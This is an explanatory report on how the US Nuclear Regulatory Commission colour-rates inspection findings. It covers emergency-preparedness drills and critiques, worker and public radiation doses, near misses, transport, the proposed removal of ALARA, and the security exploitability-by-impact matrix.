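Most real emergencies are minor. *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Update*, a set of slides by Lewis with data to May 2015, shows that Unusual Events made up the large majority of emergencies US plants had declared since 2009. Every failure in an Unusual Event is rated Green, so the rating chart can rarely produce anything higher. The NRC's *Escalated Enforcement Actions Issued to Reactor Licensees* lists five White findings on emergency preparedness at Callaway, Calvert Cliffs, Catawba and Clinton since 2000. All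 five are about plans, warning systems or drills rather than conduct in a real emergency. Four plants are a small sample, but their record does not show how well the rating chart works in practice.

### Delays and errors that the NRC excuses

In a real emergency, an operator busy restoring cooling to the reactor may have a good reason to miss the 15-minute limits for declaring the emergency and notifying the authorities. The NRC judges each event separately, but it generally issues no finding if the delay came from safety work needed to protect the public, and if the authorities still had time to act.

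The NRC's 2003 edition is more explicit about what it does not excuse, including delays caused by staff failing to recognise the emergency. A delay the licensee could reasonably have foreseen and prevented, such as one caused by too few trained people on shift, is probably also a fault in the plan.

A staff mistake that does no lasting damage to the response isn't necessarily a failure to carry out the plan. In the NRC's examples, a repair team goes back for tools but finishes the job, and engineers misdiagnose the accident until a colleague corrects them.

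Drill statistics are stricter. A wrong time on a notification form can count as a failure in a drill, even though the same error might not affect the authorities' response in a real emergency. The NRC explains that accuracy in drills measures training, procedures and corrective action, so a small error is informative even if it would have been harmless.

Sometimes the original mistake had nothing to do with emergency response. The NRC gives the example of a crew that trusts a false signal, concludes that a main steam line has broken and declares an Alert, even though other instruments show no break. The declaration was correct given the diagnosis, so if the NRC issues a finding for the misdiagnosis under another cornerstone, it rates the mistake there. Otherwise it treats the needless Alert as a failure in emergency response.

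### Why over-reaction gets a colour

A licensee can also declare too serious an emergency. The colour then depends on what public officials did as a result:

- If they took no protective action for the public, the finding is Green.
- If they ordered people to shelter, closed schools early or took another action short of evacuation, it may be White.
- If they evacuated the public, it may be Yellow.

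The NRC bases this on the added risk from an unnecessary evacuation. But the licensee does not control the local officials, so the same error can get any of three colours depending on how cautious they are. The NRC partly corrects for this by considering a Green rating if the officials' response was clearly inappropriate, such as evacuating the whole emergency planning zone because of an Alert.

A penalty for over-reaction could make operators hesitate to declare an emergency, but the colours should limit that effect. An operator who wrongly fails to declare a General Emergency risks a Red finding. Wrongly declaring one risks Yellow at most, and only if officials evacuate people. For a Site Area Emergency, failing to declare is Yellow, and declaring too early is Yellow only in the worst case. An operator who cared only about the rating would therefore still do better to declare when in doubt.

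Under the NRC's 2015 rule, such a finding "is" White or Yellow. The 2026 edition uses "may be" instead, and inspectors must consider all relevant mitigating factors before rating a finding above Green. In 2000, the NRC acknowledged that its emergency preparedness method could produce a colour more serious than a finding's actual effect on public safety. The added discretion addresses that problem but also makes the result harder to predict.

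A fault in the emergency plan can lead to over-reaction. On 27 October 2014, the NRC issued a White finding at Calvert Cliffs because staff had miscalculated the thresholds for declaring an Alert, a Site Area Emergency and a General Emergency while replacing radiation monitors on Unit 2's main steam lines. No emergency occurred, but the NRC was concerned that the error could have led the licensee to declare too serious an emergency and recommend unnecessary protective action, which local authorities might then have carried out. The finding could have been Yellow if the error had led officials to evacuate people during a real event.

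Enforcement case EA-15-072 also involved excessive caution. It led the NRC to add an example that rates unnecessary evacuation advice Green, but the NRC's 2015 revision note does not name the plant or describe what the licensee did. The addition suggests that the earlier examples gave no suitable colour for advice to evacuate people who were not in danger.

### Why drill mistakes usually get no colour

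In drills, the NRC is mainly concerned with weaknesses, meaning performance so poor that it would have prevented staff from carrying out the plan effectively in a real emergency. Licensees must formally critique each exercise and correct the weaknesses they find. A weakness that the licensee identifies in its critique is not a performance deficiency, so it normally gets no colour. Failing to identify a weakness, or to correct it in time, is a performance deficiency.

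The NRC argues that drills are supposed to expose mistakes, and that a mistake the licensee finds and corrects has little or no direct effect on safety. It also argues that if licensees were penalised for identifying weaknesses, they might identify fewer, and the skills of their emergency staff could decline. This argument depends on the NRC being able to tell when a licensee has overlooked or hidden a weakness. Otherwise the licensee could avoid both the penalty and the work of correcting the weakness.

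This protection covers people's performance but not the plan. If a crew declares the wrong emergency class because the procedure is wrong, the procedure is a deficiency even when the licensee's own critique catches it. A licensee therefore has a reason to blame the crew, since a crew error that it identifies does not count against it, while a procedural error could be rated White or Yellow. The incentive is weaker for a White finding, because a White finding that the licensee identifies itself does not move the plant out of Column 1 of the Action Matrix. The NRC tells inspectors to watch for a faulty procedure behind an apparent crew error. The distinction seems to have caused trouble in practice, since Lewis includes "Critique vs. Program Problem" in a list of near misses in the NRC's Region I.

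### The 90 percent threshold

The NRC already tolerates some failure in drills through a performance indicator called drill and exercise performance. It measures the percentage of occasions on which staff classified an emergency, notified the authorities or recommended protective action accurately and on time. The indicator is Green at 90 percent or above and White below that. The NRC argues that leaving identified weaknesses unrated is consistent with this threshold, because both allow staff to make mistakes while they practise.

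The figures come from the licensees' own critiques, so an overlooked mistake also distorts the indicator. Suppose staff fail on 12 of 100 occasions. The true result is 88 percent, which is White. If the critiques miss three of those failures, the licensee reports 91 percent and stays Green. The NRC therefore treats a missed failure as a threat to its own information:

| Type of drill | What the critique missed | Colour |
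|---|---|---|
| Full-scale | A wrong or late classification, notification or recommendation | White |
| Full-scale | A correct result that staff reached by a faulty method | Green |
| Full-scale | A weakness under a standard that is not risk-significant | Green |
| Limited | Any weakness | Green |

A correct result can hide a weakness. For example, staff might choose the right emergency class using wrong information, and the same method could give the wrong answer next time. The NRC called issuing a White finding for a single missed failure "a high standard" and defended it as necessary to keep the critiques reliable.

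The current edition defines the White cases inconsistently. The chart covers every full-scale drill, while the examples mention only evaluated exercises, which are held every two years for the NRC to inspect. A missed failure in a full-scale practice drill would be White under the chart, but none of the examples covers it.

The May 2026 revision also made the ratings for poor performance look odd. The NRC may require staff to repeat an exercise if they do so badly that it cannot find reasonable assurance that they could protect the public. In 2015, the NRC's examples rated such a performance White, along with a licensee's failure to hold its two-yearly exercise when it had no exemption. The NRC now lists both as Green, though it tells inspectors to consider separate enforcement action when a licensee does not hold an exercise. A licensee can therefore receive a more serious rating for overlooking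 one late notification than for an emergency team that failed the whole exercise. This is consistent with putting honest self-assessment first, but it makes the colour a poor guide to the team's readiness.

### Can a licensee game its own critique?

The inspector's main safeguard is to watch the exercise and judge independently what went wrong. Before revealing those observations, the inspector checks whether the licensee has recorded every weakness, or can be relied on to do so. Otherwise, the licensee could copy the inspector's list. The licensee does not have to discuss each weakness at a critique meeting, as long as it enters them all in its corrective action system.

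The NRC also guards against less obvious ways of hiding a weakness. The people running an exercise might coach a struggling crew. If the critique then omits the weakness, that is a finding, and the coaching can cause the indicator to count a success as a failure. It is also a finding if managers dismiss a well-founded criticism from one of their own evaluators and the weakness never enters the corrective action system. Inspectors must not treat every slip as a weakness, though, because a team that catches and corrects its own mistakes is showing a strength.

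These checks are weaker when no inspector is present. The NRC collects indicator data from a broad range of drills, and if a licensee graded an unobserved drill too generously, the NRC would probably not notice unless records or later drills exposed it. Even if the NRC found out, missing a weakness in a limited drill would lead to a Green finding at most. Where limited drills count towards the indicator, a licensee close to 90 percent could avoid a White result by grading generously and risk only a Green finding. Comparing success rates in drills that inspectors watched with rates in those they did not would be one way to look for this.

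The indicator can also mislead when everyone is honest. Suppose staff get all 40 classifications and all 40 notifications right but get nine of 20 recommendations wrong. The overall result is 91 percent, which is Green, although only 55 percent of the recommendations were right. For this reason, the NRC tells inspectors investigating a repeated weakness to look at each function separately.

There is some evidence that critiques and exercises fall short, but not that licensees intend this. Lewis lists drill critiques as a category of findings in Region I. In Region IV, some licensees had not fully evaluated their security departments after exercises that simulated an attack. The scenarios also tended to repeat the same loss of electrical power, with no core damage during the exercise. This left engineers and repair teams with little to do, so even an honest critique would not reveal much.

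### Ninety days, 180 days and the Clinton case

The NRC expects licensees to correct a weakness under a risk-significant planning standard within about 90 days of identifying it, and a weakness under any other planning standard within about 180 days. They have until the next two-year exercise cycle to correct less important weaknesses. Suggestions for improvement that do not address a weakness have no deadline.

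These are guidelines for deciding when an inspector should ask questions, and exceeding them is not automatically a deficiency. Analyzing the causes can by itself take 60 days or more. If a correction takes longer than the guideline, the inspector reviews the schedule, the reasons for the delay and any interim measures. A finding is appropriate if the licensee is not making its best effort, or if the delay could make the plan less effective at protecting the public.

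Deciding whether a correction worked takes more judgement, because a single recurrence of the weakness or one well-drilled team's success may not be conclusive. Inspectors look for a pattern across an entire inspection cycle. Several weaknesses in the same function can suggest an undiscovered common cause, even if the licensee has attributed each to a different cause.

An uncorrected weakness in classification, notification or protective action recommendations can be rated White. But if the drill indicator is already below 90 percent, the NRC issues no additional finding, because the indicator has already triggered closer oversight. The indicator does not directly measure dose assessment, so the NRC applies a similar test itself and rates an uncorrected weakness in that function White if it appears on more than about 10 percent of occasions. For standards that are not risk-significant, the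 same failure rate is rated Green.

The NRC leaves weaknesses that a plant finds in its own drills unrated on the understanding that the plant will correct them. On 22 August 2001, it issued a White finding at the Clinton plant because the licensee had not corrected deficiencies that it had found in drills for control room communicators in 1999 and 2000. The NRC's summary does not name the planning standard involved, but communicators pass on emergency notifications, and notification is risk-significant. Under the NRC's rules at the time, leaving a weakness of that kind uncorrected could count as a failure to meet the drill standard.

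## Radiation protection findings: dose thresholds and near misses

Nuclear plant workers wear dosimeters, and federal rules limit their annual radiation dose. When a worker exceeds a limit, the NRC can base the finding's colour on the size of the dose. When a worker escapes a dangerous dose by luck, the NRC has no such number, so inspectors judge whether the event fits the agency's written definition of a near miss.

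The NRC replaced both of its radiation protection appendices in August 2026. *Occupational Radiation Safety Significance Determination Process* (2026), Appendix C, covers workers and replaced a 2008 edition on 3 August. *Public Radiation Safety Significance Determination Process* (2026), Appendix D, replaced a 2021 edition on 7 August. Near misses involving workers could previously be rated White or Yellow and are now rated Green. For releases that expose the public, the dose thresholds for Yellow and Red are at least twice as high as before.

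Doses in this section are in rem or millirem (mrem, a thousandth of a rem). The usual annual limit for the whole body is 5 rem for a worker and 100 mrem for a member of the public.

### Doses above a worker's limit

If a worker's dose exceeded a legal limit, the colour depends mainly on how far it did so. The August edition kept these thresholds from 2008:

| Dose received | Colour | With a 5 rem limit |
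|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 times the limit | White | Up to 10 rem |
| Up to 2 times the limit, from external radiation in a very high radiation area | Yellow | Up to 10 rem |
| Over 2 and up to 5 times the limit | Yellow | Over 10 and up to 25 rem |
| Over 5 times the limit | Red | Over 25 rem |

A separate, milder scale applies to skin doses from a single radioactive particle. Doses up to five times the skin limit are rated White, and higher doses are rated Yellow. The scale is probably milder because such a particle can give a large dose to a tiny patch of skin and very little to the rest of the body.

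The second row of the table already includes some judgement about what might have happened. In a very high radiation area the dose rate can be 500 rads an hour, and the NRC's *Technical Basis for Occupational Radiation Safety Significance Determination Process* (2005) calculates that a worker there could receive 25 rem in three minutes. An hour of exposure could be fatal. A small overexposure in such a place could easily have been a very large one, so the NRC raises the colour of the finding.

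The 2005 document rates every overexposure at least Yellow, except those caused by single particles. In 2008 the NRC lowered the smallest overexposures to White to bring the colours closer to its enforcement policy, but the 2005 text was still the current technical basis in July 2026.

### The definition of a near miss

The NRC's term for a near miss is a "substantial potential for overexposure". An event qualifies when, in the words of the NRC's 2008 edition, "it was fortuitous that the resulting exposure did not exceed the limits". To decide this, the inspector tries to construct a reasonable scenario in which "a minor alteration of circumstances" would have broken a limit. The NRC lists four circumstances to consider:

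- **Timing:** could the exposure reasonably have lasted longer?
- **Source strength:** could the source reasonably have been stronger?
- **Distance:** could the person reasonably have been closer?
- **Shielding:** could something that happened to block the radiation reasonably have been absent?

The inspector asks whether the licensee had adequate controls to keep doses within the limits, regardless of the size of the possible dose. Under the definition, "no credit is given for luck".

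In one of the NRC's examples, a worker in the canal through which a plant moves used fuel picks up a piece of radioactive debris, against the work permit, and receives a dose within the limit. Similar but more radioactive pieces are lying in the same area, and any of them would have caused an overexposure. Nothing prevented the worker from picking up one of those instead, so the event is a near miss. If the more radioactive pieces had been in a locked container, an overexposure would have required a second failure, which is arguably more than a minor change in the circumstances.

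The definition can also distinguish between two events with the same dose. Suppose an unmarked source gives off 60 rem an hour where a worker is standing. The worker leaves after three minutes with a dose of 3 rem, and two more minutes would have brought it to the 5 rem limit. If the worker left because the job was finished, only luck kept the dose down. If the worker left as trained when a dosimeter alarm sounded, a control worked, and the case for calling the event a near miss is much weaker.

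However, the NRC gives no figures for "reasonable" or "minor". If the worker would have had to stay another 20 minutes, an inspector and a licensee could easily disagree about whether that was a minor change.

### What a near miss now costs the licensee

The same definition appears in both editions of Appendix C, but the colours that follow from it have changed:

| Finding without an overexposure | 2008 edition | August 2026 edition |
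|---|---|---|
| Near miss from external radiation in a very high radiation area | Yellow | Green |
| Near miss from a single particle on the skin | Green | Green |
| Any other near miss | White | Green |
| Compromised ability to assess dose | White | Green |

Under the 2008 rules, the debris case would be White, assuming the canal was not a very high radiation area. Leaving aside single particles, the licensee would have received the same colour for an actual overexposure of up to twice the limit, as it should if the NRC gives no credit for luck. The debris case is now Green. The definition still includes the sentence about luck, but that sentence only helps decide whether a deficiency is minor or Green.

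The older design was meant to cover cases that enforcement did not. The NRC explained in 2005 that enforcement, with its possible fines, applied only after an actual overexposure, and that the colour determined the response to everything else. If enforcement still works that way, a near miss after the change leads to neither a fine nor the extra inspection that follows a White finding.

The new rule should make ratings more consistent and cause fewer disputes, because it is much easier to establish whether a dose exceeded a limit than whether it could have. The NRC also still records near misses in its inspection reports so that inspectors can follow them up. But overexposures are rare, and a regulator that waits for one before increasing its inspections loses much of its early warning.

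### When nobody knows the dose

A plant can also lose the ability to tell how much radiation its workers receive, for example by calibrating instruments wrongly, misreading tests for radioactive material in the body, or using electronic dosimeters that fail to record. The NRC calls this a compromised ability to assess dose if the plant failed to measure or account for exposures that exceeded, or could have exceeded, 100 mrem to one person from external radiation. For material that a worker inhales or swallows, the threshold is 2 percent of the annual limit on intake. The two thresholds are roughly equivalent, since the annual limit on intake corresponds to a dose of 5 rem, and 2 percent of that is 100 mrem.

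In 2008, the definition required the failure to be "chronic". The NRC has since dropped that word, so the definition now covers more cases, but all of them are Green unless there was also an overexposure. A plant with faulty dosimeters may have no record of an overexposure, though its specialists can often reconstruct the dose afterwards. The worse the plant's measurements are, the harder it is for an inspector to show that the finding should be more than Green.

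A recent case at the Palisades plant in Michigan shows how the steps work. The plant is preparing to restart after a permanent shutdown. In February and March 2026, inspectors found elevated airborne radioactivity during work in two areas. The NRC's *Palisades Nuclear Plant* (2026), an inspection report dated 31 August, records that the licensee had failed to assess the internal doses of various people who had been in such areas.

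Under the August edition, the inspector first checks whether the deficiency is more than minor. It is if any of these apply:

- There was an overexposure or a near miss.
- One person received 100 mrem or more of unplanned dose because a control failed.
- The licensee failed to identify or control a serious hazard, meaning at least 1,000 mrem an hour at 30 centimetres, or air with at least 100 times the concentration that would bring a full-time worker to the annual limit.
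- The licensee's ability to assess dose was compromised, or it did not carry out required monitoring.

The last of these fits Palisades, so the deficiency counts as a finding. The next question is whether there was an overexposure. There was none, so the finding is Green, the colour the NRC gave it. The 2008 edition would have required two more questions, and the finding would have been White if the missing assessments counted as a compromised ability to assess dose.

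### Doses to the public

Appendix D rates releases of radioactive water and gas (effluents) and radioactive material that leaves the licensee's control, such as a contaminated tool. The NRC's 2021 edition had a different scale for each at the lower end. The August edition uses one scale for both:

| Colour | Effluents, 2021 | Material out of control, 2021 | Both, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Within design objectives and the federal environmental standard | Up to 5 mrem | Over 25 and up to 100 mrem |
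| White | Above those values, up to 100 mrem | Over 5 and up to 100 mrem | Over 100 and up to 500 mrem |
| Yellow | Over 100 and up to 500 mrem | Over 100 and up to 500 mrem | Over 500 and up to 1,000 mrem |
| Red | Over 500 mrem | Over 500 mrem | Over 1,000 mrem |

Suppose a badly maintained pipe leaks contaminated water into a stream, and someone who fishes there receives 60 mrem. In 2021, the finding would have been White because the dose was above the environmental standard of 25 mrem for the whole body. Now a dose above 25 mrem makes the deficiency more than minor, but the finding is Green because the dose is below the public limit of 100 mrem. A dose of 300 mrem would have been Yellow in 2021 and is now White.

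The NRC also now bases the colour for an effluent release on the dose a real person received, or the best estimate of it. In 2021, the colour followed from the dose that licensees normally calculate using a manual of standard methods. If that calculation gives 150 mrem for a hypothetical person at the site boundary, but nobody was there, the finding can now be Green instead of Yellow.

The NRC used to rate a serious failure of the effluent programme, such as having no data on a release, as White whatever the dose. It now rates such failures by dose, which raises the same problem as missing dosimeter records. The NRC notes that a plant can usually use tank volumes and samples to work out an upper limit on the dose.

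Since 2008, the NRC has capped ratings for failures in environmental monitoring, such as not testing local water, at Green, because monitoring detects radioactive material but does not control it. If monitoring reveals unexpected contamination, the inspector rates the cause as an effluent finding.

### Transport

Plants send radioactive waste and equipment by public road. Type A packages are for limited quantities, while Type B packages hold more and must survive severe accidents. In the August edition, the main transport thresholds are:

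| Fault | Green | White | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong package used | Type B not required | Type B required | Contents over 5 times the Type A limit | Over 10 times |
| Radiation outside the package above the limit | Up to 2 times, out of the public's reach | Within reach, or 2 to 5 times out of reach | 5 to 10 times | Over 10 times |
| Removable contamination on the surface | Above the limit | Over 5 times | Over 50 times | Over 100 times, and an unrestricted area is contaminated |
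| Breach of a package weaker than Type B | No contents lost | Contents lost, public dose up to 500 mrem, worker dose up to 5 rem | Public dose up to 1 rem, or worker dose up to 25 rem | Higher doses |
| Breach of a Type B package | None | None | No contents lost | Contents lost in conditions the package should survive |
| Package or contents do not meet the certificate | Paperwork, maintenance or minor contents errors | One critical parameter wrong | More than one wrong | None |

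For some bulky, low-activity material, the first row uses the radiation level at 3 metres instead of the Type A limit. A finding is Green if the simplest type of package loses its contents but nobody receives a dose. The boundaries for public doses after a breach are now 500 mrem and 1 rem, up from 25 and 100 mrem in 2021.

Other transport findings involve failures to provide information. A plant that sends certain shipments across a state without first notifying the governor gets a White finding, while a late notice is Green. Errors in emergency instructions are White if they would seriously hamper responders. A missing emergency telephone number is Green unless someone needs it in a real emergency. A plant also gets a White finding if it receives a package with radiation or contamination over five times the limit and fails to tell the carrier.

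Waste for shallow burial has its own rule, based on classes that run from A, the least hazardous, to C. Labelling Class C or more hazardous waste as a lower class is a White finding. For Class A or B waste, a labelling error is White only if it leads to improper disposal.

### Radioactive material that someone could steal

The last part of Appendix D covers quantities of radioactive material large enough to be dangerous if stolen. Category 1 quantities are larger than Category 2 quantities. If a licensee's fault contributes to an actual theft, the finding is Yellow for Category 2 and Red for Category 1. The same colours apply if the licensee delivers material to someone without a licence for it and cannot get it back. If the licensee does recover the material, the finding is White.

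Weaknesses that have not led to a loss are White at most. They include:

- a storage area where barriers or direct observation have failed and an intrusion would go undetected
- a less serious weakness in the storage area, combined with an inability to detect that material is missing
- unescorted access for someone who is not trustworthy and reliable
- no advance notice of a Category 1 shipment, or poor coordination of a Category 2 delivery, unless the effect on security was minimal
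- serious gaps in protection during transport, such as having no way to call for help

If the material is inside the plant's main guarded zone but missing from its security plan, an ineffective storage area is Green.

Here the NRC does take luck into account. If a licensee gives someone access without an adequate background check, and a later check shows that the person was trustworthy, the finding drops to Green. A delivery to an unverified recipient is also Green if the recipient turns out to have had the right licence.

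The NRC now treats potential harm much more strictly in transport than in worker safety. Using the wrong package can be rated Red even if the shipment arrives without incident, and a breached Type B package is rated Yellow even if nothing escapes. When a worker avoids a severe overexposure by luck, the finding is Green. The NRC explains that a transport breach is "qualitatively" more significant than other events with similar doses, but it does not say why a near miss should count in transport and not in worker safety.

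### Collective dose and the plant's history

Until August, Appendix C also had a branch for poor planning. Federal rules require licensees to keep doses "as low as is reasonably achievable" (ALARA), so a plant can break the rules even if every worker stays below the limits. To rate such findings, the NRC used collective dose, the sum of all workers' doses on a job, measured in person-rem. Ten workers who receive 0.5 rem each have a collective dose of 5 person-rem.

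The steps were as follows:

1. The deficiency was normally minor unless the job's dose was more than 50 percent above the plan and came to at least 5 person-rem.
2. The finding was Green if the plant's average collective dose over three years was no more than 135 person-rem per reactor for a pressurised-water plant, or 240 for a boiling-water plant.
3. Above that average, the finding was White if the job's dose was more than 25 person-rem.
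4. For smaller jobs, the finding was White if there had been more than four such occurrences, and otherwise Green.

The fourth step treats five jobs of 5 person-rem the same as one job of 25 person-rem. The NRC also anticipated some ways of gaming the rules. A licensee could not avoid the rules by splitting work into very small jobs, and a plant was not penalised for missing a "stretch goal" it had set itself.

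The second step made the colour depend on the plant's history as well as on the fault. If poor planning at a pressurised-water plant raised the dose for a job from 18 person-rem to 30, the finding would be White if the plant's three-year average was 140 person-rem, but Green if it was 130. The NRC acknowledges in its technical basis that a plant's design or a major project, such as replacing steam generators, can raise the average even if the plant's ALARA programme is sound. It uses the average because it indicates how large a radiological challenge the plant faces, and the NRC aims to send inspectors where the challenges are largest. It also says that a Green rating does not mean the fault is acceptable.

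This is a sensible way to allocate inspectors, but it doesn't resolve the objection. The NRC's general rule is to rate the deficiency without counting the plant's other problems. The agency could have rated the planning failure by its own size and considered the plant's average separately when scheduling inspections. When the oversight process began, the thresholds were also the industry medians, so about half of the plants were exempt from a White finding in this branch.

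### The proposal to remove ALARA

In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC, in Executive Order 14300, to reconsider ALARA and the linear no-threshold model behind it. Under that model, the risk of cancer rises in proportion to the dose of radiation, however small the dose. On 15 July 2026, the NRC published a proposed rule that would remove ALARA from its regulations. The proposal keeps the model, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC holds public meeting for proposed rule eliminating ALARA*.

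The NRC argues that ALARA is too subjective, encourages excessive caution at very low doses and can be enforced inconsistently. The complaint about subjectivity has some basis, since the NRC admitted the problem when it adopted the present requirement in 1991. Licensees would instead follow a "graded approach", with stricter measures as potential doses approach the limits. The NRC estimates that the whole rule would save the industry about $9.5 million a year.

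Removing ALARA while keeping the model is harder to justify. If every dose adds some risk, avoidable doses below the limit still do harm, and ALARA requires licensees to reduce them where reasonable. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told reporters that the limits would stay the same and "we're just removing the ambiguity" (McDermott, 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*). Nieh expects little change at existing large reactors. They could keep their current programmes (Nuclear News, 2026, *A closer look at NRC’s proposed rule eliminating ALARA*), but the rule would not require them to.

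The NRC deleted the collective-dose branch on 3 August, before issuing a final rule and while the proposal was still open for public comment until 31 August. ALARA was still a legal requirement, but breaking it would now usually be only a minor deficiency. Suppose 200 workers each receive 150 mrem on a badly planned job instead of the intended 60. The collective dose is 30 person-rem instead of 12, which could have been White under the old branch. Each worker's unplanned dose is 90 mrem, which is below 100 mrem, so the deficiency is now minor unless a major control also failed. A final rule would remove the requirement. If the NRC withdrew the proposal, the requirement would remain, but the NRC would have no method for rating most breaches of it.

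Other parts of the proposal could change the colours without any edit to the appendices. Under a planned extension, workers could exceed some annual limits as long as their doses stayed within a multi-year limit. A dose within the extension might not count as an overexposure. Licensees could also ask for higher public limits in some circumstances. Appendix D sets the colour thresholds for effluents and lost material as multiples of whatever public limit the NRC has approved, so at a site with a limit of 500 mrem, White would begin at 500 mrem instead of 100.

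The executive order set a deadline of 23 November 2026 for final rules, and NRC officials said in March that they were on course to meet it, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). The radiation rule was still a proposal on 18 September. That day, Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur, the senior Democrats on the subcommittees that oversee the NRC's budget, questioned it in a letter to Nieh (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026).

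Murray and Kaptur asked the NRC for its scientific basis for replacing ALARA with fixed thresholds, its reasons for averaging workers' doses over several years, and the circumstances in which it would allow higher dose limits for the public. They also asked whether it had consulted radiation workers and evaluated the effect on collective dose, and requested ten years of exposure data as a baseline. Those data would help show whether doses rise once ALARA is gone. The new Appendix C would not reveal a rise as long as each worker stayed within the limits. Murray and Kaptur gave the NRC 15 days to reply and asked what results would lead it to restore a requirement it had removed.

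## Security findings: ease of exploitation against impact

When the NRC rates a fault in a plant's security, it judges how easily an attacker could have found and used the fault, and how far this would have weakened the plant's defences. The inspector rates each on a three-step scale and reads the colour from a table. The NRC has no dose to measure here, and it does not assume that an attack has happened, although it does assume an emergency when it rates emergency plans.

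Most of the rules are in the NRC's *Baseline Security Significance Determination Process for Power Reactors* (2026), which took effect on 9 July 2026. The document is Part I of Appendix E and covers routine inspections.

### Why an attack has no useful probability

A gap in security can attract an attack, so analysts have no stable attack rate to use in a core-damage calculation. Closing the gap does not make the rate stable either, because attackers may wait or choose another plant.

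The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox raised this objection to US government methods that multiply threat, vulnerability and consequence. In *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* (2008), he argued that the three factors are not independent. He recommended modeling how attackers pursue their goals with the information they have, instead of assigning probabilities directly to what they will do.

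NRC staff give a more practical reason in *Recommended Revisions to the Baseline Security Significance Determination Process* (2025). They cannot use their tools to estimate how often attacks happen or how often guards fail without "overly conservative or unrealistic values". They reject setting the probability of an attack at 1.0 instead as inaccurate, although the NRC does the same for emergencies when it rates emergency plans.

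The NRC would use the number differently in the two cases. For emergency plans, it ranks the lost functions directly, without multiplying anything. In a core-damage calculation, assuming one attack a year would make almost every serious fault Red. Red begins at a rise in core-damage frequency of 10⁻⁴ a year, so any fault that raised the chance of core damage during an attack by more than one in 10,000 would be Red.

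### The first method, April 2000 to February 2001

The NRC once tried to connect security to its reactor risk method. It issued the first version of Appendix E on 21 April 2000, and the staff combined its security procedure with the one for reactor safety to rate mock attacks. The first such finding received a preliminary colour of Red. It came from the Quad Cities plant in Illinois, where the licensee failed to protect two of four target sets. A target set is a minimum group of equipment or operator actions whose loss would probably cause serious core damage or expose used fuel.

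The NRC's *Initial SDP Determinations Downgraded in Significance* says the combination "did not yield appropriate results". The staff wrote an interim method with no link to reactor safety, the Commission approved it, and the finding became White. In a news release on 8 February, the NRC (2001) explained that the original method overestimated the significance of exercise findings and so led to a stronger response than the findings warranted. It also admitted that some of its security rules were hard to interpret and that it had not always explained them consistently to licensees. The NRC's *Change Notice 01-005* (2001) replaced the method on 27 February, calling it "incompatible with assessing the significance of inspection findings".

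The NRC dropped the method because its colours looked too severe. It's hard to tell whether they were, because the NRC had no independent measure of how serious it is to lose two target sets in an exercise. A real attack that succeeded in the same way would probably have damaged the core, so red was a defensible rating of the exercise result. But nobody knew how likely such an attack was, which made red hard to defend as a statement of annual risk.

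The interim method had critics too. The NRC's *Physical Protection Significance Determination Process* (2001), slides for a public meeting that October, records that the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, considered the method broken. The group first wanted the link to reactor safety restored, then settled for a simpler model based on a staff proposal. The Nuclear Energy Institute wanted licensees to handle exercise deficiencies themselves, much as they do in emergency drills. NRC staff were reluctant to let a rating depend on who had found the problem. They also pointed out that security must provide "high assurance", while emergency planning needs only "reasonable assurance".

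One staff proposal would have based the colour on why the defenders lost. Losing a complete target set would have been White if, for example, the people running the exercise made a mistake, and Yellow if the protective strategy was flawed. Losing several target sets through such flaws would have been Red, so a result like the one at Quad Cities could have been Red again.

Another proposal was to define the interim method's terms more carefully. The staff conceded that words such as "predictable", "repeatable" and "programmatic", all three of which are in the 2026 rules, would remain subjective however well the NRC defined them.

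### From the draft to the final rules

Two cases in 2022 persuaded the staff that they again needed a new method. In one, a member of the public entered a plant's protected area, its main guarded zone, through an unlocked door, and security officers detected the intruder at once. NRC staff disagreed about whether the rules made this finding White or Green. In the other, the NRC first assessed a poorly maintained vehicle barrier as White. Both findings ended as Green, after effort that the staff considered out of proportion to the result.

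In October 2025 the staff sent the Commission their proposal, with an undated draft of the NRC's *Baseline Security Significance Determination Process for Power Reactors*. The Commission never decided whether to adopt the proposal. It had ruled separately that changes to rating methods no longer need its approval, and for that reason the NRC's *Staff Requirements Memorandum SECY-25-0087* (2026) let the staff withdraw the proposal on 11 June. The staff issued the final rules four weeks later.

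The final rules keep the draft's two scales, its table of colours, its averaging rule and its worked examples. The main differences are:

- Failing to protect less sensitive documents is now a minor deficiency with no colour. In the draft it was Green.
- The draft had a separate flowchart for errors in a plant's list of target sets. The final text drops it, though the list of figures still includes it, and inspectors now rate these errors on the two general scales.
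- The final rules contain their own tests for minor deficiencies. A fault that does not reach even "low" on the impact scale is minor.

### Two scales and nine boxes

Impact is low, medium or high, depending on how far the fault reduced the plant's ability to defeat the design basis threat, which is the NRC's term for the attack that a plant's security must withstand. The impact is low if one armed responder could not have done their job, medium if several could not, and high if a full shift could not. When a fault fits more than one description, the inspector uses the highest rating.

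Likelihood of exploitability runs from Level I to Level III. The inspector places the fault on whichever of these lines apply:

| Criterion | Level I | Level II | Level III |
|---|---|---|---|
| People involved in a one-off human error | Only staff in the most sensitive positions | Staff and contractors with unescorted access | Visitors and others without such access |
| Duration of a fault in training, procedures or processes | Under 30 days | 30 days to a year | Over a year |
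| Who could have identified the fault | Not readily observable, predictable or repeatable | People with access to the site or its ordinary procedures | Anyone, from public information or observation |
| Share of the perimeter detection system affected | Limited or isolated | Several consecutive sections | Over 75 percent, or a component that is a single point of vulnerability |

The NRC separates one-off errors from "programmatic" faults, which are faults in procedures, because an attacker can plan to exploit a bad procedure but can't predict a guard's momentary lapse. If nobody can establish how long a programmatic fault lasted, the inspector assumes it lasted more than a year. Poor records therefore count against the licensee, whereas in radiation protection they can hide an overexposure that would have given the finding a more serious colour rating.

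The two results give the colour:

| Impact | Level I | Level II | Level III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Green | Green | Green |
| Medium | Green | Green | White |
| High | Green | White | Yellow |

No box in the matrix is Red, and the specialised rules in Part I also stop at Yellow or White. A finding under Part I can be rated higher only through Appendix M, a fallback method based on managers' judgement that the NRC expects to use rarely. Suppose that for two years a plant's training left every guard on a shift unable to carry out the protective strategy, and that anyone could have learned this from public information. Under the matrix, this finding is Yellow, which puts the plant in Column 3 of the Action Matrix, whereas a Red finding would put it in Column 4.

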